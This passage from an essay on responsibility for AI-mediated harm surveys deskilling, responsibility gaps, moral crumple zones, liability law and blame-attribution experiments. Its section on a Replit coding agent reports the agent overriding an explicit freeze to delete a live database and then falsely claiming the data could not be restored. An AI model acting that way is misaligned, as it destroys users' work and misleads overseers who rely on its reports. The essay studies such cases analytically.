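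An agent account cannot explain this, because the system had no part in the examinations where detection fell. An instrumentalist can say that the doctors became careless, but not why experienced doctors at four centres did so in the same few months. A mediation account explains it easily. Someone who works with a tool that marks suspicious spots may learn to wait for the mark and search the rest of the image less actively, and the habit persists when the marks are gone.

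Whether this happened is less certain. The study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors to AI use, so other changes over the winter could explain the drop. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may search less carefully. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without it before. If the tool helps at all, as many trials suggest, either the doctors had lost a lot of skill in three months or the patients and working conditions had changed.

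Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained, but they did not record where the doctors looked. Tracking doctors' eyes before and after they got used to the tool could show whether they search less, and introducing the tool at randomly chosen centres could separate its effect from that of workload.

These doctors already worked without the tool in nearly half of their examinations. If the tool caused the drop, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it, and hospitals would also need to measure doctors' detection rates without the tool and retrain those whose rates fall. The drop also makes it harder for doctors to supervise the tool.

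### People who feel more capable

An assessment of what AI does to people has to include what they gain from it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026) reports a 2025 study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day, based on diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Participants most commonly reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives.

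Some of the gains were small, such as identifying the part needed to repair a door, but others were larger. Koh, a parent in Singapore, had not known anything about support services for an autistic child, or even what to ask. A chatbot helped Koh judge whether the clinicians knew their subject. Charmaine, also in Singapore, credited AI with better emails, more respect from male colleagues and higher pay.

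These are reports of how people felt, and Beacock and colleagues warn that such a boost may not turn into lasting ability or real power. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells chatbots, and the sample did not include people who had tried one and given up. But participants' reports also included doubts. Travis, an American who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". His fear of losing one ability after gaining another is what we would expect from Ihde's point about amplification and reduction.

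The interviews also suggest that trust may not be why people rely on AI. Sal, a medical student, discovered only after a long exchange that a chatbot's investment advice included a made-up figure. He kept using the chatbot and said he had never trusted it. Rhonda, a business owner, kept using a chatbot that had failed to deliver an investor presentation ten hours before the meeting, leaving her to write it herself. If people keep using AI after serious errors because it is useful, labels warning of errors will probably do little to change their habits. This is consistent with the case of the Meta employee who followed an automated answer despite its footer.

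People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, and they also used chatbots with fewer limits and for more sensitive matters. They would lose the most from a ban and could be hurt the most by a bad reply. Preventing harm therefore has to be more selective than keeping vulnerable people away from chatbots, which would have deprived Koh of a way to question the clinicians.

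### The deleted database

In the cases so far, a person's action came between the system and the injury. Before AI agents were in wide use, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that this kind of human involvement would become less common. They described a system as more agentic the less its designers specify how to reach a goal, the more directly it affects the world without human intervention, the more it acts as if pursuing a goal, and the further ahead it plans. They also insisted that a system being more agentic does not relieve the people who build it of responsibility.

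A case from July 2025 has most of these features. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

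An instrumentalist can blame Lemkin for trusting important data to an experimental tool. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because it makes his instructions irrelevant even though they were the right ones.

The agent account better explains why the command ran. The model had a clear freeze instruction in its input and produced a destructive command anyway, so it had some tendency to override or lose track of prohibitions during a long task. Engineers can test for that tendency by giving many models the same instruction and counting the violations. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked", is much weaker evidence. A person might write that after such a mistake, but a model can write it whether or not anything like panic led to the command.

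On a mediation account, Lemkin needed a technical barrier but had only an instruction. He had stated the freeze in the conversation, but the harness still allowed the agent to write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. A separate database would have protected the live data even from a model that ignored every instruction.

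The model's tendency best explains why it issued the deletion command, but the best repair did not follow from that explanation, because the deletion did so much damage only when no barrier stood in its way. Even in this case, part of the danger depended on a person's judgment, since a user who believed the false report about recovery would have given up the data for good.

### Can mediation predict a harm?

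These cases renew the worry that mediation theory can fit any result. If the planners in Minab ignored warnings, a mediation theorist can say that the pace shaped their judgment, and if they never got warnings, that the screen did. If the Polish doctors had found more adenomas after using AI, the theorist could have said that the tool made them better at spotting adenomas. If covert persuasion had worked, the theorist could have called that mediation too.

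This would not trouble Mühlhoff (2025), who argues in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* that AI systems should be seen as "assemblages", networks that include users, their data and labour, companies and machines, rather than as autonomous agents. He defends this view as a critical stance that helps people ask who benefits, and explicitly not because it is truer than its rivals. In the case of Minab, the stance would direct attention to the former senior officers who now work for Palantir, some of them at Central Command's headquarters. That is worth investigating, but it doesn't help a planner identify which records to distrust, which an account that aims to prevent harm has to do.

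The agent account can explain just as little. After an agent has deleted a database, anyone can say it had a tendency to delete databases. That tendency explains something only if engineers can measure it beforehand and find that models with more of it cause more deletions. Tendencies are easier to measure in models than in people, because a company can run the same model through thousands of trial tasks in a day, while an experiment on human habits takes months and needs volunteers.

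The experiment proposed for the mailbox, which changes the screen and the model separately, would test a mediation account in the same way. For targeting software, an exercise could plant outdated records among genuine ones and vary whether the screen shows each record's age, how long the planners have, and which model ranks the targets. If the mediation account is right, planners will reject many more of the outdated records when they see the dates or have an hour instead of a minute.

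Such an exercise would also help assess the changes made since the strike. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), and Palantir's new features have reportedly caught some anomalies. Without planted errors, nobody can tell how many errors the features miss, or whether planners who know about the new checks have stopped doing their own.

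## Responsibility: who answers for a mediated harm

Better screens might prevent another strike on a school, but the parents in Minab would still have nobody to answer for the strike there. Some philosophers think that harms involving AI can leave people in this position even after a complete and honest investigation. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should be responsible but nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

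### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer's manual describes how a machine will behave, and anyone who runs it as described accepts responsibility for the results. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nothing you knew about candles would have let you control it.

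Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the traffic, and one leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift's settings have changed since the sale and that nobody could have predicted the delay. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures him.

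Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, with no error in its orders or its aim. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they could know the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning system can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular case.
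3. The system itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. Nobody else is in a position to be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.

Matthias defends premise 2 with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix any error. Someone who trains a neural network gets a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, and can only test it. If the system also learns during use, mistakes are part of how it learns, so its maker has to allow them.

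Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose a wrong target, and once it learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. An officer who orders artillery to fire accepts the risk of a stray shell, but Sparrow thinks this reasoning doesn't extend to a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He also thinks we can hold the weapon responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity. Dismantling the weapon wouldn't punish it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them and understand too little to be responsible themselves.

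Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because he holds that someone must be responsible for each death in a just war. Matthias instead concludes that morality and law have to adapt, because he thinks people will never give up learning machines.

The argument needs adjusting to fit the mailbox assistant. Matthias's point about learning during use applies only loosely, because the model's parameters don't change while the research leader uses it, although nobody could have predicted the leaked sentence. Sparrow is writing about machines that act on ends of their own. Nobody reviews the assistant's replies in setting C, but we have no evidence that it has such ends, so we lack his main reason for excusing the people around it.

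Sparrow also sees a version of the problem when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire because software has turned radar data into an icon that means "enemy", and the pilot has no time to check it. The planners who saw an old record as a recommended target may have been in a similar position.

### Which premises fail

Someone who regards an AI system as a full moral agent rejects premise 3. Sparrow allows that a machine might one day qualify, but points out that we would then have to mourn its destruction in battle, which would defeat the purpose of sending it instead of a soldier.

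A more modest agent account, which explains harm by a system's dispositions, weakens premise 2 but doesn't affect premise 3. A company that has tested a model for such dispositions knows something about what it is releasing. Matthias anticipates this reply and writes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, an error is still possible, so the figure doesn't establish who is responsible for one. But we often blame people because they had this kind of knowledge. We blame a drunk driver, for example, even though he doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all.

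Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. A manufacturer can have full control over the decision to sell even if it lacks control over a particular error.

A mediation account rejects premise 2 for another reason. Matthias writes that when programmers lose control over a machine, part of that control passes to the environment in which it operates. He considers this environment unpredictable because it contains so many people and situations. But in the mailbox case it also contains an approval screen, a set of permissions and that morning's instructions, all of which people chose. Several people therefore controlled how likely such a sentence was to leak, even though nobody chose the sentence itself.

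Others deny the gap by attacking premise 4. Schulzke answers Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* by placing the weapon within the military chain of command. *Uncovering the gap* argues that, depending on how we think of AI agency, the problem reduces to either the older problem of many hands or the older question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI with the Golem and other artificial servants of legend, and attributes the ethical risk to people shifting their responsibility elsewhere rather than to the machine's autonomy. Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from any advanced technology.

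These replies shrink the gap a good deal but don't remove it, because makers, commanders and users might all take reasonable care and a system might still do harm. Matthias himself gives an example in which the machine does no learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Sparrow worries that such cases would become normal for a whole class of weapons.

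### Symmetry and the escape from blame

The mediation account has its own difficulty with blame, which comes from Latour. As Arzroomchilar and Novotný present his view, the gunman and the gun are both responsible for a killing because neither could have done it alone. Critics object that if every actant shares responsibility, each human can blame the other actants. The leader could say that she didn't leak the result, because a network of herself, a model, a screen and a journalist did.

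In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) defend a recent version of the idea. Their example is Noah, a boy who learned to wash his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic and developed a compulsion. In a study, his family tries a wristband that measures his pulse and skin and alerts him when his stress rises. The therapists don't fully understand how it processes the data, the engineers don't treat patients, and Noah can't fully control what he does under stress. Kropp and Renner conclude that we can't attribute responsibility to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises in the relations between them.

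Suppose the wristband stays silent during a bad week and Noah washes his hands raw. His father, who doubted the device from the start, wants an explanation, and a set of relations can't give him one. Kropp and Renner partly answer this problem by defining accountability as something that attaches to whoever must justify the outcome. They also observe that people in a badly coordinated network know too little about one another to act responsibly. This suggests that the engineers should have a duty to tell the therapists when the device is unreliable. But such a duty has to belong to somebody, so assigning it means treating the people involved as separate actors again.

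The objection to Latour is weaker if responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that it isn't divided like a pie, with smaller slices for each extra guest. Two people who push a third off a roof are each fully responsible for the fall. By the same reasoning, adding the approval screen to the causes of the leak doesn't reduce the leader's responsibility. It doesn't make the screen responsible either. Followers of Latour can therefore still describe how the leak happened symmetrically, provided they don't use that description to decide who should answer for the leak.

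### What Verbeek's reply leaves open

Verbeek avoids the problem differently. He holds that technologies shape and widen human responsibility but bear none themselves. For example, ultrasound created a decision for which expectant parents are now responsible.

Arzroomchilar and Novotný doubt that Verbeek is entitled to this reply. If moral agency belongs only to combinations of people and things, they argue, he has no grounds for singling out the human part. Verbeek sees freedom in artifacts, and one of his examples is the energy-saving bulb. When such bulbs made lighting cheap, people began to light gardens that had always been dark, and used more electricity than before. Arzroomchilar and Novotný answer that people, unlike the bulbs, could have foreseen this and taken precautions.

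Verbeek denies that he gives technologies the agency of people. Whether or not he is right, he could adopt the principle in the bulb example that people have a duty to take precautions, however much things affect them, because only people can take them.

Even with that addition, the reply doesn't settle who owes what. The approval button in setting B, where the leader sees only a summary, has widened her responsibility in Verbeek's sense, because she has now approved the message. Showing her the full text would have widened it too. She could fairly be expected to answer for a message she was shown in full, but when she sees only a summary, she may only be taking the blame for a designer's choice. Verbeek's account describes how a technology makes someone a decider, but it needs a further rule for when that is fair.

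### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can be assigned unfairly. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but they kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", and a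 presidential commission wrote that only human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that it was harder to see the decisions of the designers who left out the indicator, the managers who saved money on maintenance, and the regulators who let them. Meta's spokesperson likewise focused blame on the nearest human by calling the employee careless for following an AI agent's answer.

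To tell fair blame from a crumple zone, we can ask whether an ordinarily careful person with the same information and time would have prevented the harm. At Three Mile Island, such a person probably would not have. Elish's opening example is harder to judge. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, because she had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that nearly always works.

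The comparison should therefore be with a careful person at the end of a long shift, not at one alert moment. If few people could do the job properly for hours, whoever designed it shares the blame.

### Answering without being at fault

People who suffer harm may feel that someone owes them something even when nobody has been careless. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that they are right. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong runs over a child. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged, called it bad luck and drove on.

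Kiener's explanation is that the driver is strictly answerable. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. "Strictly" means that they needn't have been at fault. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. He may only need to say that he did his best and failed.

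The argument for this comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but can't, the reason remains, and you should take them tomorrow or make it up to them somehow. Similarly, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians still applies after he has failed to protect one, and answering to the parents is part of the next best way to fulfill it. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to the case, not as a proof.

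Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, as do the testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed, so Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

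This rejects premise 1, but only for one kind of responsibility. Matthias defines people as responsible either because they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or because they rightly attract resentment or praise. On Kiener's account, some people must explain the harm, but possibly nobody deserves resentment for it. This would partly satisfy Sparrow, who thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and why it happened, but he also wants someone we could justly punish for a war crime.

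The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm they had no chance to foresee. According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener replies that an earlier chance to take precautions is enough. For example, the driver could service his brakes even though he couldn't foresee the harm to this particular child.

A more practical worry is that if a dozen people owe an explanation, each may wait for the others. Kiener says the real challenge is managing so many responsible people, and suggests that those with a greater share of responsibility may have to answer first. He admits that the shares are hard to work out because theories of causation disagree about them. The order matters less to the parents in Minab than getting a first answer. If American forces hit the school, as officials have told reporters, the people who chose and approved the target owe the parents an explanation,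 even if the Pentagon's review finds nobody at fault.

### Who owes what for the leak

Strict answerability lets us divide responsibility for the mailbox leak. The journalist's question helped to cause the leak, but the journalist had no duty to guard the collaborator's secret and so doesn't have to answer for it. The assistant can't have duties. The leader and the companies that made the model and the harness had duties, so they may all have to answer to the collaborator. How much blame they deserve depends on the setting.

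| | A: she edits and sends | B: she approves a summary | C: it works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Owes an answer and deserves most of the blame | Owes an answer and deserves some blame | Owes an answer, and deserves blame only if her instructions or checks were inadequate |
| Makers of the harness | Owe an answer for not marking confidential material | Deserve most of the blame if they could expect people to click without reading | Deserve blame if they could have limited access and didn't |
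| Makers of the model | Owe an answer if a known tendency contributed | The same | Deserve blame if the model often ignores clear instructions and they released it anyway |

In A, the leader had the sentence in front of her. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, argues that people who decide with the help of AI remain responsible and have to evaluate the reasons it gives them. Using AI, she writes, is not like having a gun to your head. A ready-made draft makes a sentence easier to overlook, but one careful reading would have been enough to catch this one.

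Setting B is closer to Babushkina's main example, in which someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal they can't see, with only a program's estimate that it is a dog. The program has a high reported success rate. Unknown to the adopter, it recognises wolves by the snow in the background, so a wolf photographed on grass may pass as a dog. The adopter should ask how the estimate was made before taking the animal home to their family. Likewise, the leader could have refused to approve messages she hadn't read, and she knew that some of her mail was confidential.

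But few people would open all forty messages after the first week, and a designer who has seen people use approval buttons would know that. If the university disciplines the leader because the log records her approval, she is in a moral crumple zone. A fair inquiry would blame her for relying on the summaries and the designer for making them so uninformative.

Responsibility in setting C depends on where the collaborator asked for the result to be kept quiet. If her request was in the old exchange, the assistant had an instruction to respect confidentiality and the information it needed to follow it. Baum and colleagues would call this a compliance failure, for which the system's provider answers. If she made the request over coffee, the assistant couldn't have known about it. The leader should have told it which results were secret, an omission Baum and colleagues call a specification failure.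 They add that the collaborator keeps her right to an answer even though she can't reconstruct how the assistant arrived at the reply.

It is also possible that everyone in C took reasonable care. Then nobody deserves blame, and the gap is real in that sense. The collaborator still gets an explanation and an apology, which may be enough for a leaked result but would not be for a bombed school.

### What the law decides

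Courts have to decide who is responsible even while philosophers disagree. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline used a version of the agent account in its defense. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him the money.

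Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded the passenger, Moffatt, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

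The tribunal's view of the chatbot is instrumentalist, but its reasoning about Moffatt is closer to mediation. The chatbot's answer contained a link to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada said Moffatt should have followed it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't. So it considered what the chatbot's answer gave him reason to believe, and refused to make him the crumple zone. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case concerned a wrong answer, not an action a system took by itself.

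California's Assembly Bill 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, rules out arguments like Air Canada's. It rejects the agent account as a defence but does not choose between the other two accounts. In the mailbox case, a harness maker could still blame the leader's instructions, and the leader could blame the approval screen. A mediation account would supply much of the evidence for both arguments.

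The law closes less of the responsibility gap than it may seem to, because a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Matthias makes the same argument about systems he calls autonomous. A company that had tested its model and seen it leak would have trouble arguing this, while one that had never tested it might find it easier, unless the court decides that a careful company would have run the tests.

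The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because people who suffer harm don't have to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and was developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and this caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

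Matthias's robot dog would be an easy case under these rules. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they judge whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence resembles Matthias's argument, although member states may restrict it.

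The directive is closest to an agent account that relies on dispositions, since liability depends on what the product tends to do, but it holds the manufacturer liable. It also has elements of mediation, since courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could be expected to use it, so a misleading screen can be a defect. A third person's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, which makes it harder to use an operator as a crumple zone. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, much as Zimmerman's view of shared responsibility would suggest.

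Strict liability differs from strict answerability. Kiener's lorry driver can clear himself of blame by showing that he took care, whereas a manufacturer must pay for a defect even if it took every care. It can, however, pay without explaining anything to the victim beyond the evidence a court orders it to disclose.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, so parents in a case like Adam Raine's could bring a claim in Europe. It covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, which would probably exclude a business database like the one Replit's agent deleted. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. The collaborator whose result reached a journalist would therefore get nothing under the directive and would have to sue for negligence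 or breach of confidence. In those claims, what the leader and the makers could have known would matter again.

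## Attribution: what calling AI an agent does to people's judgment

A court can refuse to treat a chatbot as separately responsible for an error, as the Air Canada tribunal did. But most people who judge an AI failure are customers, colleagues or newspaper readers, and how the failure is described may affect whom they blame. Supporters of the mediation account can therefore argue on practical grounds that we should avoid the word "agent" even if it were accurate, because it leads people to blame companies too little and makes users careless.

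Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes much the same case to lawmakers. Writing "AI makes a decision" into a law hides the people who chose the data, set the threshold and decided to use the result. Brookings recommends verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank" for AI, keeping "decide" for people and institutions. Lawmakers could write that a particular contractor uses a particular developer's face-matching program, with a defined threshold, instead of writing "AI verifies identity".

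Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Agent language leads people to hold the system more responsible.
2. It leads them to hold the companies behind the system less responsible.
3. It makes them check the system's work less carefully.
4. Describing the system as a mediator of human action avoids these effects.
5. Therefore we should describe it that way.

### Blame for the system

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 American students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students rated everyone's responsibility on a scale up to 100.

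| Average responsibility | Agent wording (57 students) | Instrument wording (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages hardly differ, but Petersen and Almor warn that they are a poor guide because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They therefore also ran a regression that accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that analysis, students with little experience held the AI more responsible under the agent wording, while students with more experience did not (p = 0.032 for the interaction). Few students had much experience (the median was 10 out of 100). The study is therefore modest evidence that the wording affects some readers.

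The system's behavior seems to matter more than the grammar used to describe it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the system decided for itself.

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Effect size |
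|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. Participants blamed the AI more than the user once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made little further difference. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, participants gave the human a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision.

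These participants were responding to facts about who chose what. If readers blame a system more because agent language accurately conveys that the system chose the method, the added blame should not count as a distortion.

Calling an AI system a tool may not prevent such blame. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports an earlier study of 746 people, who judged stories about an AI driving assistant that only warned the driver, by voice or by vibrating the wheel. In stories that ended in a crash, participants rated the assistant's responsibility 47 points higher on a 200-point scale when it was active than when it was not, and the driver's 28 points lower. Yet they agreed that the assistant was a tool. A follow-up with 194 people, about a warning system without AI, found no significant shift of this kind.

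One set of experiments suggests the opposite. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, predicted that working with an AI would increase the blame on the human. In four studies with about 1,800 people in total, a bank employee handles loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The team makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nobody knows which of them caused it. Participants used sliders to divide the responsibility between the two.

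The employee's share was 7 to 14 points out of 100 higher when the teammate was an AI, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although in the first study they gave themselves slightly less than half. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. In the study that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect.

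Wording could still affect blame, because the result compares an AI with a human, while the practical argument compares two descriptions of an AI. A system that people call an agent could get more blame than one they call a tool and still get less than a human colleague would. But the result suggests a danger in the word "tool". If people blame the employee more when the system seems less autonomous, a description that plays down its autonomy could push the employee further into the moral crumple zone without drawing any attention to the company.

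### Blame for the company

Nyilasy and colleagues included no slider for the bank or the software's maker, so their study can't show whether companies escape blame. Petersen and Almor did ask about the company, and they report that students at every level of experience held it less responsible under the agent wording, with a stronger effect among the more experienced. The practical argument depends on this finding more than any other, but the evidence for it is weak.

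The company's average rating was slightly *higher* under the agent wording. The regression doesn't clearly support the claim either. In a model of this kind, the effect of the wording is a constant plus a part that grows with the student's experience. Petersen and Almor report test statistics of −2.01 for the constant and +2.42 for the part that grows. Because the signs are opposite, the effect should shrink as experience rises from the bottom of the scale, and may then reverse. A reversal would mean that the wording led some students to blame the company more and others to blame it less, which fits the nearly equal averages better than a general drop does.

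The two stories also differ in content, not only in grammar. The agent version says Dr. A.I. relied on "what it knew" about users, while the instrument version mentions "the company's data". Readers who blame the company more after the second version may do so because it reminded them of the company. In that case, a journalist could keep the active verb and add the company's name.

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, with about 160 people, added the system's developer to the story. The developer had ignored a warning from its own security tests in the case where the user ordered the hacking, and had skipped the tests in the case where the AI chose it. The AI's blame differed significantly between the two cases, but the developer's did not. Adding the developer also lowered the user's ratings, mainly where the user had only asked for money, and left the AI's largely unchanged.

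So people can blame a system heavily without blaming its maker less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the system's autonomy, because the developer's misconduct changed along with it. Participants also rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. People who have to divide a fixed sum in damages might judge differently.

### Care in checking

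In a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label changes how carefully people check a document. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and analysed the results of 813 who then completed an experiment. Each manager had 20 minutes to find planted errors in five job descriptions or budgets. The drafts were the same for all three groups, but one group read that they came from an AI tool the managers had used, another that they came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, and the third that they came from Alex, a human employee.

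Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Wiles and colleagues found differences only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart (23% of those surveyed). The last column of the table shows the average for the AI-tool group plus the estimated effect of the AI-employee label.

| Managers whose firms list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee |
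|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct, fell by about 16%. Managers in such firms who thought the drafts came from the human Alex did no worse than those who thought a tool had written them, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group, Krass quotes a manager whose firm has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

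If the 23% also held among the 813, this subgroup contained about 190 managers, or some 60 for each label. According to the preregistration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), the researchers balanced the groups by field, by how often managers reviewed other people's work and by daily AI use, but not by whether the firm listed AI agents. The label's effects on accuracy and on requests for a second reviewer differed between the two kinds of firm at the 5% significance level, but its effects on accountability differed only at the 10% level.

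Firms that list AI agents on their charts also tend to be larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues tested firm size, being in the technology industry and daily AI use, and none produced the same pattern. That makes the charts a more plausible explanation, but other differences between the firms could still matter.

The consulting firm BCG, where three of the four researchers work, summarises the article *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) as showing that managers found 18% fewer errors when an AI was labelled an employee. The summary mentions more than 1,200 managers but leaves out the main qualification, that the effect appeared only in a minority of firms.

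The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The managers had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Six months without a reported serious failure is some reason to check less. In the tool's description, the manager used it to draft the documents, which makes any errors more clearly the manager's own. To isolate the label's effect, an experiment would have to give the tool and the AI employee the same history and the same user.

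Asking for a second reviewer was usually the right choice, not a sign of carelessness. Managers gained bonus tickets if they asked after finding fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they asked after finding more than half, and the average manager found well under half. In the firms that listed AI agents, managers with the AI-employee label made the right choice for their own performance about 17 percentage points more often than those with the tool label. They seem to have checked less well but recognised that someone else should look. A second review takes a colleague's time, and whether more errors get through depends on how carefully the colleague reads.

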